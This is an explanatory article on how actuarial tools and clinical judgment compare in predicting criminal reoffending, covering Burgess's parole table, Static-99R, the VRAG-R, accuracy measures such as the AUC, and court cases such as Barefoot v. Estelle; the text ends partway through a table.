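# Actuarial and clinical judgment in predicting reoffending

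## Predicting who will reoffend, and two ways of doing it

Reoffending, or recidivism, is committing a new offence after release. Courts, parole boards, prisons and psychiatric hospitals try to predict it when they decide whether to hold a defendant before trial, how long to imprison an offender, whom to release early and whom to confine for treatment. They can have an experienced person study the case and form an opinion, or they can score the case on a fixed list of facts and look up how often earlier offenders with the same score reoffended. Researchers have compared the two methods for about a century, and scoring has usually predicted reoffending as well as expert opinion or better.

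### A parole decision

Parole is release under supervision before a sentence ends. In Pennsylvania in the late 1970s, a prisoner with a maximum term of two years or more became eligible for it after serving half of that term. Prison staff wrote a summary recommendation, and the case then went to a parole analyst. An interviewer, either a board member or a specialist examiner, then met the prisoner and made a final recommendation to the board. The interviewer could read the earlier reports, and also rated the prisoner's prospects under supervision, risk of future crime, risk of future dangerous crime and potential for assault.

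*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a study of parole decisions that Carroll and colleagues published in 1982. Interviewers saw 1,035 inmates between October 1977 and May 1978. The parole board reached a final decision on 743 of them and granted parole in 84.7% of those cases. It departed from the interviewer's recommendation only once, so in practice the interviewer alone made the forecast. Within a year, the board considered about a quarter of the parolees to have failed because they had returned to prison, absconded, committed a crime or broken a condition of their parole.

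A board can make two kinds of error, and Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021) describe the harm each does in *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*. If the board fails to recognise a dangerous prisoner (a false negative), it puts the public at risk. If it mistakes a harmless prisoner for a dangerous one (a false positive), it attaches an unjustified stigma to that person and takes away their liberty without making anyone safer. How many needless refusals are acceptable to prevent one serious crime is a question of values that forecasting methods cannot settle.

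The two errors also differ in how easy they are to detect. When a parolee robs a shop and the police catch him, the board finds out. But the 114 or so prisoners whom the Pennsylvania board turned down were not on parole that year, so no follow-up could count how many of those refusals were mistakes.

### Collecting information and combining it

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, argued in a 1954 book that forecasting has two parts, which people tend to treat as one. Someone collects information about the case, and then a person or a procedure combines it into a forecast. The long dispute over whether experts or formulas predict better concerns only the second part.

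Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, repeat that test scores, interviews and life histories can all be combined either by formula or by expert judgment. They are correcting a common misreading, in which defenders of formulas prefer test scores and defenders of experts prefer interviews and life histories. A psychologist who forms an impression from personality questionnaire scores is combining test data by judgment. Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck did the reverse when they put facts from young people's histories into tables that forecast delinquency.

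A formula can therefore use information from an interview. Its items may include a skilled clinician's rating on a scale or a nurse's note that a patient seems "withdrawn" or "uncooperative". Grove and Meehl's most striking example is a scale that Wittman published in 1941 to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock treatment. Many of its 30 items were psychiatrists' impressions, such as whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character in the psychoanalytic sense, but a fixed rule added them up.

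The same reasoning applies to the usual defence of the parole interview. Gottfredson and Moriarty, in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgments in Criminal Justice Decisions*, give a prisoner's demeanour as an example of information that a human can use but a statistical device cannot, at least not readily. An interviewer could still rate demeanour from one to five, and the device could include that rating as an item. Whether this would improve prediction has to be tested. Harris, in *What Community Supervision Officers Need to Know About Actuarial Risk Assessment*, describes a test of other subjective items. Wormith and Goldstone (1984) followed 203 men paroled from Canadian penitentiaries and added items such as the prognosis at release and police recommendations to a model that already contained criminal history and similar facts. The additions barely improved how well the model separated men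 who succeeded on parole from those who failed. This was one small sample, and a different judgment might have added more.

Meehl's distinction between collecting information and combining it is not perfectly sharp. Dawes and colleagues concede that almost every item in a statistical model involves some human coding, and that it is not always clear where coding stops and combining begins. If one item is an expert's impression of the whole person, it is unclear whether the expert has collected a fact or already made the forecast. A formula whose only item was the interviewer's overall opinion of the risk would just reproduce the interviewer's judgment.

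Practitioners who use both methods still have to choose which forecast to follow when the two disagree, as they do in a sizable share of cases in most settings. Some practitioners argue that using both makes the dispute over the methods unnecessary. Grove and Meehl reply with the example of a dental school applicant. If the equation predicts that the applicant will do well and the admissions committee, looking at the same facts, predicts failure, the school cannot both admit and reject the applicant.

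### The same prisoner, judged twice

A hypothetical 26-year-old prisoner is serving a sentence for burglary and has four earlier convictions and one breach of prison rules in the past year.

In clinical, or unstructured, judgment, an expert chooses the relevant information, weighs it and combines it without a fixed rule. The word "clinical" comes from psychology and psychiatry, but researchers also apply it to the judgments of parole board members and probation officers. An interviewer using this method might notice that the man has an offer of work from a cousin and that all his burglaries date from a period of heavy drinking that has since ended, and conclude that the risk is low. A colleague might give more weight to his four convictions and conclude that it is high. Because the method has no set procedure, neither has made a procedural mistake.

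An actuarial tool consists of a fixed list of items, a fixed rule for combining them into a score, and a record of how often people with each score have reoffended. Suppose that a simple one gives two points for burglary, two for four or more convictions and one for a breach of prison rules. The man scores five. Of the 1,000 earlier prisoners in the record who scored five, police arrested 450 within three years of release, so the forecast for him is 45%. A clerk would reach the same total as a psychiatrist. The cousin's job offer and the drinking do not affect his score, because they are not on the list.

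Structured professional judgment lies between the two methods. The expert must rate a fixed list of risk factors but uses judgment to decide the final risk level.

The example uses the three items from the statistical model that Carroll and colleagues tried on the Pennsylvania parolees, but the points and the table are made up. None of the interviewers' ratings correlated with any measure of failure on parole by more than 0.06, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The three-item model did better, at 0.22. Dawes and colleagues rightly call even that "(very) modest", since a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in outcomes.

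Both methods remain in everyday use. Palo Alto University's *Use of Violence Risk Assessments Tools a Growing Global Phenomenon* summarises a 2014 survey of 2,135 mental health professionals in 44 countries. They had used an instrument in just over half of their violence risk assessments in the previous year.

### Measuring whether a forecast was any good

A forecast of reoffending means little without a follow-up period, the time after release during which researchers count new offences, because the rate depends heavily on how long that period is. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 24 States in 2008* (2021) found that police arrested about 66% of these state prisoners within three years of release and 82% within ten.

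Those percentages are base rates. A base rate is the share of a group that reoffends in the follow-up period, and it is the forecast to make about a member of the group when nothing else is known about that person. Because of base rates, the percentage of correct forecasts is a poor test of skill. Someone who predicted that every one of those prisoners would be arrested within ten years would have been right 82% of the time without reading any of their files.

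Researchers rely on the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a tool ranked a randomly chosen reoffender as riskier than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Suppose 100 people leave prison and 40 reoffend. Pairing each reoffender with each non-reoffender makes 2,400 pairs. If the tool gave the reoffender the higher score in 1,680 pairs, and there were no ties, its AUC is 1,680 divided by 2,400, or 0.70. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Harris explains that the AUC is popular because it does not depend on the base rate or on where an agency draws the line between high and low risk. This makes it convenient for comparing tools tested on different groups of people.

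The AUC does not measure calibration, which is how closely a tool's predicted rates match the observed ones. A tool might predict reoffending rates of 10%, 20% and 40% for its low, middle and high groups when the true rates are 20%, 40% and 80%. Every figure it gave a parole board would be half the true rate, but doubling its predictions would not change the AUC, because the groups are already in the right order.

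Officials often also want to know what share of the people labeled high risk do reoffend. This share, the positive predictive value, changes with the base rate even when the tool stays the same. Suppose a tool labels as high risk 70% of those who will reoffend and 30% of those who will not.

| Of 1,000 people released | Base rate 50% | Base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders labelled high risk | 350 of 500 | 70 of 100 |
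| Non-reoffenders labelled high risk | 150 of 500 | 270 of 900 |
| Positive predictive value | 350 of 500, or 70% | 70 of 340, or about 21% |

In the second group, nearly four out of five people labeled "high risk" would not have reoffended. Serious violence is much rarer than offending in general, so forecasts of it have this problem more often.

All of these measures require knowing who reoffended, but researchers have records only of people who came to official notice, usually through a new arrest, charge or conviction. The National Academies' *The Limits of Recidivism* (2022) points out that such records miss undetected crime, and that some people are more likely to be arrested because of who they are or where they live. Its committee called recidivism "an imprecise proxy at best" for a return to criminal behaviour. Dawes and colleagues say that recorded offences are a small minority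 of those that parolees commit. Recorded base rates therefore underestimate actual reoffending. Some apparent false positives are people who reoffended without being caught, and a tool that predicts arrest partly predicts what the police will do. Parole records can also overstate reoffending. The Pennsylvania board counted technical violations as failures, though these need not be crimes.

### From parole tables to 400 tools

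Statistical forecasting of parole outcomes goes back to 1928, when the Illinois parole board published a study in which the sociologist Burgess tallied favourable and unfavourable facts about 3,000 parolees. Meehl's 1954 book started a wider controversy by reviewing about twenty comparisons of formulas with clinical judgment, in nearly all of which the formula did at least as well. In 1974 Ennis and Litwack likened psychiatrists' predictions of dangerousness to "flipping coins", and in 1981 John Monahan reviewed the five studies then available and estimated that clinicians were right a third of the time at best. The American Psychiatric Association cited these findings to the US Supreme Court in *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983) and argued that psychiatrists should not testify about long-term dangerousness at all, but the Court found "no merit" in the argument. According to Viljoen and colleagues,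 researchers then stopped arguing that nobody should make such forecasts and tried to improve them, because judges would keep asking for them. Encouraging results in the 1990s led to many new instruments, both actuarial tools and tools for structured professional judgment. By 2010 there were more than 400, and a 2009 survey found them in 88% of American pretrial detention agencies. But in 2014 the legal scholar Sonja Starr wrote that there was "no persuasive evidence" that the tools forecast reoffending better than judges do, and in 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, which had once supported pretrial risk tools, turned against them out of concern that they may deepen racial and ethnic inequities.

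## How a statistical risk tool is built and scored

To build an actuarial tool, a researcher needs the files of people who left prison or hospital some years ago and a record of which of them reoffended. The researcher looks for facts in the files that distinguish the reoffenders from the rest, assigns points to each fact, and adds up every person's points. The share of people at each score who reoffended becomes the forecast for anyone who gets that score later. Tools usually predict less well for people outside the group that supplied the data, so the last step is to test the tool on new people.

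### Burgess's parole table

In the early 1920s, researchers disagreed about whether case files held enough information to predict parole violation. Sam Warner took 300 men who had succeeded on parole from the Massachusetts Reformatory and 300 who had violated it, and compared the two groups on about sixty items. The files described the fathers of 25% of the successes and 22% of the violators as drunkards, and most of the other items separated the groups no better. Warner concluded in 1923 that the parole board would gain almost nothing from the information it was ignoring. Hornell Hart replied the same year that Warner had not tested which differences were too large to be due to chance. For instance, 4% of the violators had reported that their mothers had been arrested or jailed, but none of the successes had. Hart argued that many such small differences, added into one score, could predict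 well. He wanted a board to be able to look up a prisoner's score and learn that, say, 19% of earlier men with that score had violated parole.

Ernest Burgess produced the first working statistical risk tool in his 1928 study for the Illinois parole board. He used the files of 3,000 paroled men, 1,000 from each of three institutions. Meehl's 1954 book mistakenly gives the total as 1,000, probably because that was the size of each institution's sample. Burgess classified the men by 21 factors, including offence, criminal record, age, family conditions, work record and punishments in prison.

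For each of 21 factors, Burgess gave a man one point if his subgroup's rate of parole violation was below the prison average and nothing if it was above. He then added up the points. At Joliet prison, 28.4% of the paroled men violated parole. The rate was 12.2% for men who had worked regularly before their conviction, 24.3% for irregular workers, 30.3% for casual workers and 44.4% for men with no work record. Regular and irregular workers therefore each got one point for work record, and the other two groups got none. Burgess used the violation rates in the Joliet data to decide which facts were favourable, although some later accounts suggest that expert opinion decided it.

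| Points | Joliet men who violated parole | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 1 of 68 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 3 of 140 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 8 of 91 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 16 of 106 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 25 of 110 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 30 of 88 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 126 of 287 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 57 of 85 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 19 of 25 | 76.0% |

A new prisoner at Joliet who had only casual work before his conviction gets no point for that factor. If nine of the other twenty factors are in his favour, he scores nine and his forecast is 43.9%. Irregular work would have earned him a tenth point and lowered his forecast to 34.1%.

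One man in 68 violated parole at the top of the table, and 19 in 25 did at the bottom. Burgess counted violations of parole, which need not be crimes, although Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, describes the violators as men who committed further crimes. Burgess also counted only violations that officials recorded before the parole period ended, so a man who finished his parole and robbed a bank a month later counted as a success.

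### The tally against two psychiatrists

Two prison psychiatrists had also given opinions on prisoners' chances, sorting them into likely violators, unlikely violators and doubtful cases. Comparing the tally with these opinions requires a cut-off that turns it into a yes-or-no forecast, and accounts of the result differ because they use different cut-offs. Recht predicts success for anyone with at least ten points. The figures in the passage of Meehl's book reproduced in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* match a cut-off of seven.

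| Forecaster | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Tally, cut-off at ten points | 86% | 51% |
| Tally, cut-off at seven points | 76% | 69% |

Both sets of figures for the tally can be calculated from the Joliet table. With the cut-off at ten, 603 men were predicted to succeed and 520 did, while 397 were predicted to fail and 202 did. With the cut-off at seven, 890 were predicted to succeed and 681 did, while 110 were predicted to fail and 76 did. Predictions of failure are more often correct at the lower cut-off, but that cut-off identifies only 76 of the 285 men who violated parole.

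The psychiatrists predicted success better than the tally did if the cut-off is seven, but no better if it is ten. Their predictions of failure were weaker. Someone who picked names at random from the Joliet list and predicted violations would have been right about 28% of the time. If the first psychiatrist's cases were like the Joliet men in general, his 30% accuracy in predicting violations shows almost no ability to spot violators.

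The comparison was not quite even. The psychiatrists could call a case doubtful and leave it out, and Burgess did not report how often they did so, whereas the tally had to classify everybody. But Burgess tested the tally on the same men he had used to assign its points, which favored the tally. That advantage was probably small, because he had 1,000 men, only 21 factors and no finely tuned weights.

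### Choosing the items and the weights

Some of Burgess's factors would not be accepted in a modern tool. His "social type" factor included hobo, ne'er-do-well, drunkard, gangster, recent immigrant, farm boy and drug addict, and one man could easily be several of these. Burgess did not have a second person code the same files to check for agreement. He also counted the nationality of the prisoner's father. A factor can be statistically useful and still be inappropriate for a court to use. The law review article *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (2026) places his work, and that of Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck, in the history of eugenics.

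Critics soon objected that Burgess gave every factor the same weight, although some plainly mattered more than others. The Gluecks weighted their factors in a 1930 study. They traced 510 men for five years after their parole from the Massachusetts Reformatory ended in 1921–22. They kept the factors most closely related to later conduct, out of about fifty, and used seven in their table for parole boards. Each man's score was the sum of the failure rates of the subgroups he belonged to, so factors with larger differences between subgroups affected the total more. The rate of "total failure" was 7.1% among men with the lowest scores, 82.8% among those with the highest, and 63.3% overall.

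The Gluecks' method sounds obviously better, but the gain from weighting is usually small. The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the general argument in 1979, and a little arithmetic shows why he was right. Take four items measured on the same scale, and suppose that the best possible weights for them are 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the items are unrelated to one another, the correlation between the best-weighted total and a plain, unweighted total is the sum of the weights divided by the square root of the number of items times the sum of the squared weights:

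10 ÷ √(4 × 30) = 0.91

Items in criminal files are usually related. Men with many convictions, for example, tend to have more prison terms and worse work records. If every pair of the four items correlates at 0.3, the equally weighted total correlates with the best-weighted total at 0.97. The equally weighted total's correlation with reoffending is the best-weighted total's correlation multiplied by 0.97, so if the best weights gave a correlation of 0.30, equal weights would give 0.29.

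The ideal weights are unknown, so researchers estimate them from a sample, and the estimates partly depend on who happened to be in it. Equal weights leave much less to estimate beyond the direction in which each item counts. Studies of several correctional systems found that simply adding up favourable items could work better in practice than more sophisticated methods. In 1974, Dawes and Bernard Corrigan reported good results even from models with ad hoc or random weights, as long as each item counted in the right direction.

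Equal weighting fails when one item matters far more than the rest. If the best weights are 10, 1, 1 and 1 and the items are unrelated, the correlation between the equally weighted total and the best-weighted total drops to 0.64, because the three nearly useless items together outweigh the useful one. Tool builders therefore often compromise by using whole-number points and letting a few important items earn more than one.

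### Static-99R

Static-99R is a ten-item scale that predicts whether men convicted of a sexual offence will commit another. It differs from its predecessor, Static-99, only in the weights for age. Static-99 was already the most widely used scale of its kind in Canada and the United States. In a 2007 survey of American evaluators who assess men for civil commitment (confinement for treatment after a sentence ends), 95% used Static-99 always or most of the time.

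| Subject | Items |
|---|---|
| The man | Age at release; whether he has ever lived with an intimate partner for two years running |
| General criminal record | Number of earlier sentencing dates; non-sexual violence as part of the current offence; convictions for non-sexual violence before it |
| Sexual offences | Number of earlier charges and convictions; any conviction for an offence without physical contact |
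| Victims | Any unrelated victim; any victim who was a stranger; any male victim |

All but one of these concern criminal record or age. The scale has no item for remorse, progress in treatment or how the man behaves in an interview.

Static-99R grew out of a shorter scale called the RRASOR, which uses four of the same items. Earlier sexual offences earn up to three points, and being under 25 at release, having an unrelated victim and having a male victim earn one point each, so totals run from 0 to 6. Suppose a 23-year-old man with no earlier sexual offences is serving a sentence for a sexual offence against a young man he did not know. He gets one point for his age, one for having an unrelated victim and one for having a male victim, for a total of 3.

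On Static-99R the same victim would count under three items, since he was unrelated, a stranger and male. The evaluator would then score the offender's relationship history, his other convictions and any non-sexual violence, and apply the revised weights for age. The evaluator adds up the scores and looks up the reoffending rate of earlier men with the same total, as a parole board could have done with Burgess's table.

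*The RRASOR, Static-99R and Static-2002R All Add Incrementally to the Prediction*, a Canadian government report, compared three related scales on 7,491 sex offenders in twenty samples. Static-99R and the 14-item Static-2002R both predicted sexual, violent and general reoffending somewhat better than the four-item RRASOR. Static-2002R has four more items than Static-99R but did not predict measurably better, although earlier studies had found that it did.

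Taken alone, a high RRASOR score goes with a higher risk of reoffending. In the same report, however, once the researchers took the other two scales into account, a high RRASOR score went with a lower risk of violent and of general reoffending. Overlapping items carry some of the same information, so the weight of each depends on which others are in the equation. A weight copied from one tool into another may therefore be badly wrong.

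Two tools with similar overall accuracy can also rate the same man differently. Barbaree and colleagues scored 262 sex offenders on five actuarial tools in 2006. Only 20 men were in the high-risk group on all five tools or in the low-risk group on all five.

### The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide

The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, or VRAG, was one of the first actuarial tools for violence. Its developers studied male offenders whom a maximum-security psychiatric hospital in Ontario had assessed or treated, and built the scale from the characteristics that correlated most strongly with later violent offending. A clinician scores 12 items, and the total places the offender in one of nine risk categories.

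One item of the original VRAG was the total score on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, a long rating scale that requires a trained assessor. The 2013 revision, VRAG-R, replaced that total with the score on the part of the checklist that covers antisocial behaviour. The developers also enlarged the sample, keeping most of the original men, and added an item on sexual offending so that one tool could replace both the VRAG and a variant for sex offenders.

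Much of the VRAG-R's reputation came from its predecessor, which had more than 60 replications with an average AUC of 0.72. *A Systematic Review of the Predictive Validity of the VRAG-R* (Au, Naeem and colleagues, 2026) covers 15 studies of the revised tool, with a total of 3,932 people in seven countries.

| Type of reoffending | Studies | Pooled AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
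| Any | 10 | 0.71 | 0.67–0.75 |
| Violent, not counting sexual offences | 8 | 0.72 | 0.68–0.76 |
| Violent, counting sexual offences | 7 | 0.72 | 0.69–0.75 |
| Sexual | 5 | 0.65 | 0.61–0.68 |

The VRAG's developers describe an AUC of 0.71 or more as high and 0.64 as moderate. By that standard, the attempt to make one tool predict sexual offending too has had limited success. Three studies of sex offenders alone found even lower AUCs for sexual reoffending, between 0.56 and 0.63.

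The pooled figures also don't show differences between groups. In the one study of women, which had 525 participants, the AUC was 0.69 for any reoffending and 0.68 for violence, slightly below the overall result. Of three studies of young offenders, two found acceptable accuracy and one did not. Neither of the two studies of violence inside institutions found that the VRAG-R predicted it, although the original VRAG had. None of the 15 studies took place in the United States, and most participants were white men.

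Au and colleagues rated all 15 studies as having a high risk of bias, mainly because of how the researchers analysed and reported their data. Most included little information about calibration. The smaller studies also showed a slight pattern that would arise if researchers had left some disappointing results unpublished. The true averages may therefore be a little lower than those in the table.

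### What happens with new people

When a researcher tests many items on one group of people, some items will separate reoffenders from the rest by luck. If sixty items, about as many as Warner had, are all useless, and the researcher keeps any whose difference would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, about three will pass. They will make the tool look better in the original group but won't improve its predictions for the next one. Fitting the weights closely to the original group has the same effect. The problem is larger for machine-learning methods because they can search through far more complicated combinations of items than a sum of points, which gives them many more ways to fit chance patterns.

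Even the RRASOR, a scale with only four items, had an AUC that fell from 0.71 in the study that created it to an average of 0.66 across 34 later studies, which covered 11,031 men. Static-99's average AUC was 0.68 across 63 samples.

Researchers recognized early that a table should be tested on different people from those used to build it. In Minnesota they divided 1,192 men paroled between 1922 and 1927 into an "operating" group and a control group of almost the same size, to build a table from one and test it on the other. Splitting a sample removes the advantage a table gets from chance patterns in the data used to build it. But both halves come from the same prisons in the same years, so the test doesn't show how well the table will work when the law, the police or the prisoners change.

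Predicting reoffending among people released after a tool was built is a harder test of the tool. *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health* (Sivak, Forsman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test of FoVOx, a 12-item online tool that estimates the chance of a violent reconviction within one or two years of discharge from forensic psychiatric care in Sweden. FoVOx had an AUC of 0.77 in the nationwide data used to create it. With its original weights unchanged, it had an AUC of 0.69 at one year and 0.71 at two years among 767 patients discharged between 2014 and 2023.

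Luck may not explain the whole drop. The original data included people whom forensic services had treated in prison, while the new group included only patients whom a court had sentenced to forensic care. These patients stay under close supervision until discharge. Sivak and colleagues did not separate the effect of this difference between the groups from the effect of luck.

The researchers then built a new version, FoVOx2, on 906 discharged patients, of whom 172 committed a new violent offence. They first included six predictors that earlier research supported: sex, age at discharge, previous violent crime, schizophrenia-type disorders, alcohol problems and drug problems. A computer procedure then added other predictors one at a time, as long as each passed a loose statistical test. To limit overfitting, they aimed for about ten reoffenders per predictor considered, which allows about 17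 predictors. The additions included personality disorders and treatment with clozapine, an antipsychotic drug. They also dropped two of the old items, including employment before admission.

The new version's AUC was 0.77 at both one and two years, six to eight points higher than the old version's. This difference probably overstates the improvement, because the new version was tested on the patients used to build it, while the old version was tested on later patients. Sivak and colleagues used bootstrapping to estimate how much of the new figure was due to chance. They drew 500 random samples from their patients, allowing the same patient to appear more than once, repeated the model-building on each sample, and measured how much better the models did on the sample that produced them than on the full group. The correction lowered an overall measure similar to the AUC from 0.75 to 0.72. The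 old version scored 0.69 on that measure in its test on later patients, so the likely gain is about three points. This estimate is provisional until someone tests FoVOx2 on patients discharged after 2023.

A hospital using the old version would still have faced Burgess's problem of choosing a cutoff. Flagging every patient with a predicted risk of at least 5% would have identified 90% of those who reoffended violently within two years, but would also have flagged 65% of those who did not. A 20% cutoff would have flagged 22% of the violent reoffenders and 7% of the others.

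## How experts judge risk, and where they go wrong

An expert who judges risk without a tool starts afresh with each case and rarely checks earlier forecasts against what happened. Researchers who did check found that experts could tell dangerous people from harmless ones somewhat better than chance, and that some of their mistakes followed patterns.

### From the file to an opinion

An assessment usually starts with a file of police reports, convictions, diagnoses and notes on conduct in prison or hospital. The expert then interviews the person about his childhood, the offence and his plans, and tries to work out why he offended and whether those reasons still apply. Suppose a man stabbed his business partner while drunk, after learning that the partner had cheated him. The expert may conclude that the risk is low because the man has stopped drinking and the partnership is over.

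People ordinarily explain violence by the attacker's reasons, as in "Jones hit Smith because Jones thought Smith made a threat". In *Assessing the Risk of Violence*, the psychiatrist Douglas Mossman (2000) explains why even a correct account of this kind may not support a long-range forecast. The beliefs, desires and moods behind an assault often last only hours or days. Knowing them may help a hospital decide whether a patient is safe tonight, but over several years, slow-changing features such as age, poverty, drinking habits and willingness to stay in treatment matter more.

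### The patients released after *Baxstrom v. Herold*

The best-known early test of experts' risk judgments came from a lawsuit. New York kept prisoners who became mentally ill in two hospitals for the criminally insane, and could hold them there after their sentences ended. Johnnie Baxstrom's maximum sentence ended in 1961, but the state recommitted him to the same hospital as a civil patient. In February 1966 the US Supreme Court ruled that this procedure had denied him equal protection of the law. New York then transferred nearly 1,000 patients in the same position to ordinary mental hospitals, and some of them later went home.

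Joseph Cocozza and Henry Steadman, researchers in the state's mental health department, followed 967 of these patients, who were reputed to be exceptionally dangerous, for four and a half years. In one sample, 98 patients returned to the community. Police arrested 20 of them and courts convicted 11, but half of the 18 convictions were for public drunkenness, disorderly conduct or vagrancy. Cocozza and Steadman therefore counted violent acts against people that led to either an arrest or a return to hospital, and found that 14 of the 98 had committed one.

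This is weaker evidence that psychiatrists could not recognise danger than many people thought. Researchers treated the patients' confinement as a forecast of violence, although its legal ground was that they were still mentally ill. The patients had also spent an average of 14 years in these hospitals and were middle-aged when they left, and the ordinary hospitals presumably discharged the ones who seemed safest. Viljoen and colleagues report that many early studies also inferred forecasts from decisions, such as whether to release a patient.

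Cocozza and Steadman also looked for facts that separated the violent patients from the rest. The best combination was being under 50 and scoring at least 5 out of 15 on a scale of criminal history. Eleven of the 36 patients who met both conditions were violent, compared with 3 of the other 62. Detaining all 36 would have prevented most of the violence but confined 25 people who were not violent.

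### *Barefoot v. Estelle*

In 1981, John Monahan estimated that clinicians were right in at most one in three predictions of violence over several years among people in institutions who had already been violent and had a diagnosis of mental illness. By then he also thought that prediction might be possible and ethically appropriate in some circumstances. Many later writers repeated the one-in-three figure without these qualifications.

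Both sides used the estimate in *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), a U.S. Supreme Court case. A Texas jury had convicted Thomas Barefoot of murdering a police officer. For a death sentence, the jury had to find a probability that he would commit further violent crimes and remain a threat to society. His four earlier convictions, for drug offences and unlawful possession of firearms, involved no violence.

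The prosecution called two psychiatrists, John Holbrook and James Grigson. Neither had examined Barefoot or asked to. Each based his opinion on a long hypothetical question that described Barefoot's record and the killing. Holbrook called Barefoot a "criminal sociopath" and said no treatment could change him. Grigson placed him "above ten" on a ten-point scale of sociopaths and said that the chance of further violence was "one hundred percent and absolute". The jury deliberated for an hour before giving the answers that meant a death sentence.

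The American Psychiatric Association told the Court that about two out of three long-term forecasts of violence were wrong. The Court upheld the sentence by six votes to three. It reasoned that excluding psychiatrists made little sense when the law already allowed untrained jurors to forecast dangerousness. It also said that a ban would cast doubt on the forecasts that judges and parole boards make every day. The majority accepted that many professionals doubted the forecasts, but thought the defence could put those doubts to the jury through cross-examination and its own experts. Barefoot's lawyers had called no expert at the trial. The majority also argued that an expert who claims certainty is easier to discredit.

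Justice Blackmun, dissenting, wrote that a layperson with the relevant statistics could do at least as well as a psychiatrist. A lower court had found that forecasts become much more accurate when someone has a pattern of repeated violence. Blackmun replied that this might be true, but the prosecution had shown no such pattern in Barefoot's life. His main disagreement with the majority was over whether jurors can recognize an unsound forecast when it is delivered confidently. The majority thought cross-examination would enable them to, while Blackmun thought a doctor's authority would outweigh it.

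Perlin et al. (2024), in *Their Futures, So Full of Dread*, call *Barefoot* the most roundly criticised criminal procedure decision in modern history. In *Heller v. Doe* (1993), the Supreme Court stated that psychiatrists' predictions of violence by the mentally ill were inaccurate, yet courts kept accepting them. In *Coble v. Texas* (2011), a psychiatrist who had not seen the defendant for 18 years judged him a high risk without using a risk assessment tool. The American Psychological Association advised against relying on such opinions, but the Court declined to hear the case and the death sentence stood.

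### Better than chance, but not by much

Monahan's "one in three" figure for clinicians is a positive predictive value, so it depends heavily on how common violence is. Cocozza and Steadman's best combination of age and criminal record was right about 11 of 36 patients (31%), which is no better. A low positive predictive value cannot show that the clinicians had no skill.

In one of the studies that Monahan reviewed, Kozol and colleagues followed 435 offenders for five years. Of the 49 whom clinicians had thought dangerous, 35% were violent, which fits the "one in three" estimate. Only 8% of the other 386 were violent. The group that clinicians thought dangerous was therefore more than four times as likely to be violent as the rest, even though most people in it were not.

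Mossman used the AUC to measure skill separately from the base rate. He could calculate it for four of the studies in Monahan's review. The average was 0.67, but the results varied widely. A 1976 study by Cocozza and Steadman gave 0.48, and Kozol's gave 0.76. The other two concerned Patuxent, a Maryland institution for offenders whom the state classed as "defective delinquents". The state's own report gave 0.82, but Steadman's later examination gave about 0.58. Each study also reported only yes-or-no judgments, so Mossman had to assume the shape of the rest of the curve. The average supports the claim that clinicians have some skill, but does not measure it precisely.

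In *Assessing Predictions of Violence*, Mossman (1994) reanalysed 58 data sets from 44 studies and found that mental health professionals predicted violence substantially better than chance. For long-term forecasts, past behaviour alone seemed to predict better than the clinicians did. Elsewhere, he has described clinicians' accuracy as "modest".

A clinician might beat chance just by knowing that young men are more often violent than old women. Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner (1993), in *The accuracy of predictions of violence to others*, designed a study to rule this out. They recruited patients at a psychiatric hospital's emergency department and identified 357 whom clinicians thought likely to be violent towards others in the next six months. They matched these patients with others of the same age, race, sex and admission status who had not raised this concern, so general knowledge about age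 or sex could not produce a difference between the groups.

The researchers interviewed the patients and someone who knew each patient well, and checked official records. They counted any incident in which a patient laid hands on someone or threatened someone with a weapon. Of the patients the clinicians had thought dangerous, 53% were violent, compared with 36% of the matched patients who had not worried them. The clinicians had therefore noticed something beyond the four matched facts. But they had failed to identify the violent patients in the matched group, and their forecasts about women were no better than chance.

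The 53% is well above Monahan's one in three, but Lidz and colleagues counted violence that never reached the police, which made the base rate much higher. The difference therefore does not show that the Pittsburgh clinicians were more skilled than those Monahan reviewed.

Experts have done about as well with sex offenders. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon (2004), in *Predictors of Sexual Recidivism*, combined 95 studies of more than 31,000 sexual offenders. They measured accuracy by the gap, in standard deviations, between the average ratings of those who reoffended and those who did not. The gap for unstructured clinical opinion was 0.40 for sexual reoffending and 0.24 for other violent reoffending. If ratings in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, these figures correspond to AUCs of about 0.61 and 0.57.

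### Signs that feel telling

Hanson and Morton-Bourgon also tested the signs that experts commonly rely on. For several of these signs, the table shows the gap between reoffenders and others, and the AUC that the gap implies under the same assumption about bell curves.

| Feature of the offender | Gap for sexual reoffending | Approximate AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to comply with supervision | 0.62 | 0.67 |
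| Has conflicts with intimate partners | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Has deviant sexual interests | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Minimises the offence | 0.06 | 0.52 |
| Denies the offence | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| Lacks empathy for the victim | −0.08 | 0.48 |
| Has little motivation for treatment | −0.08 | 0.48 |

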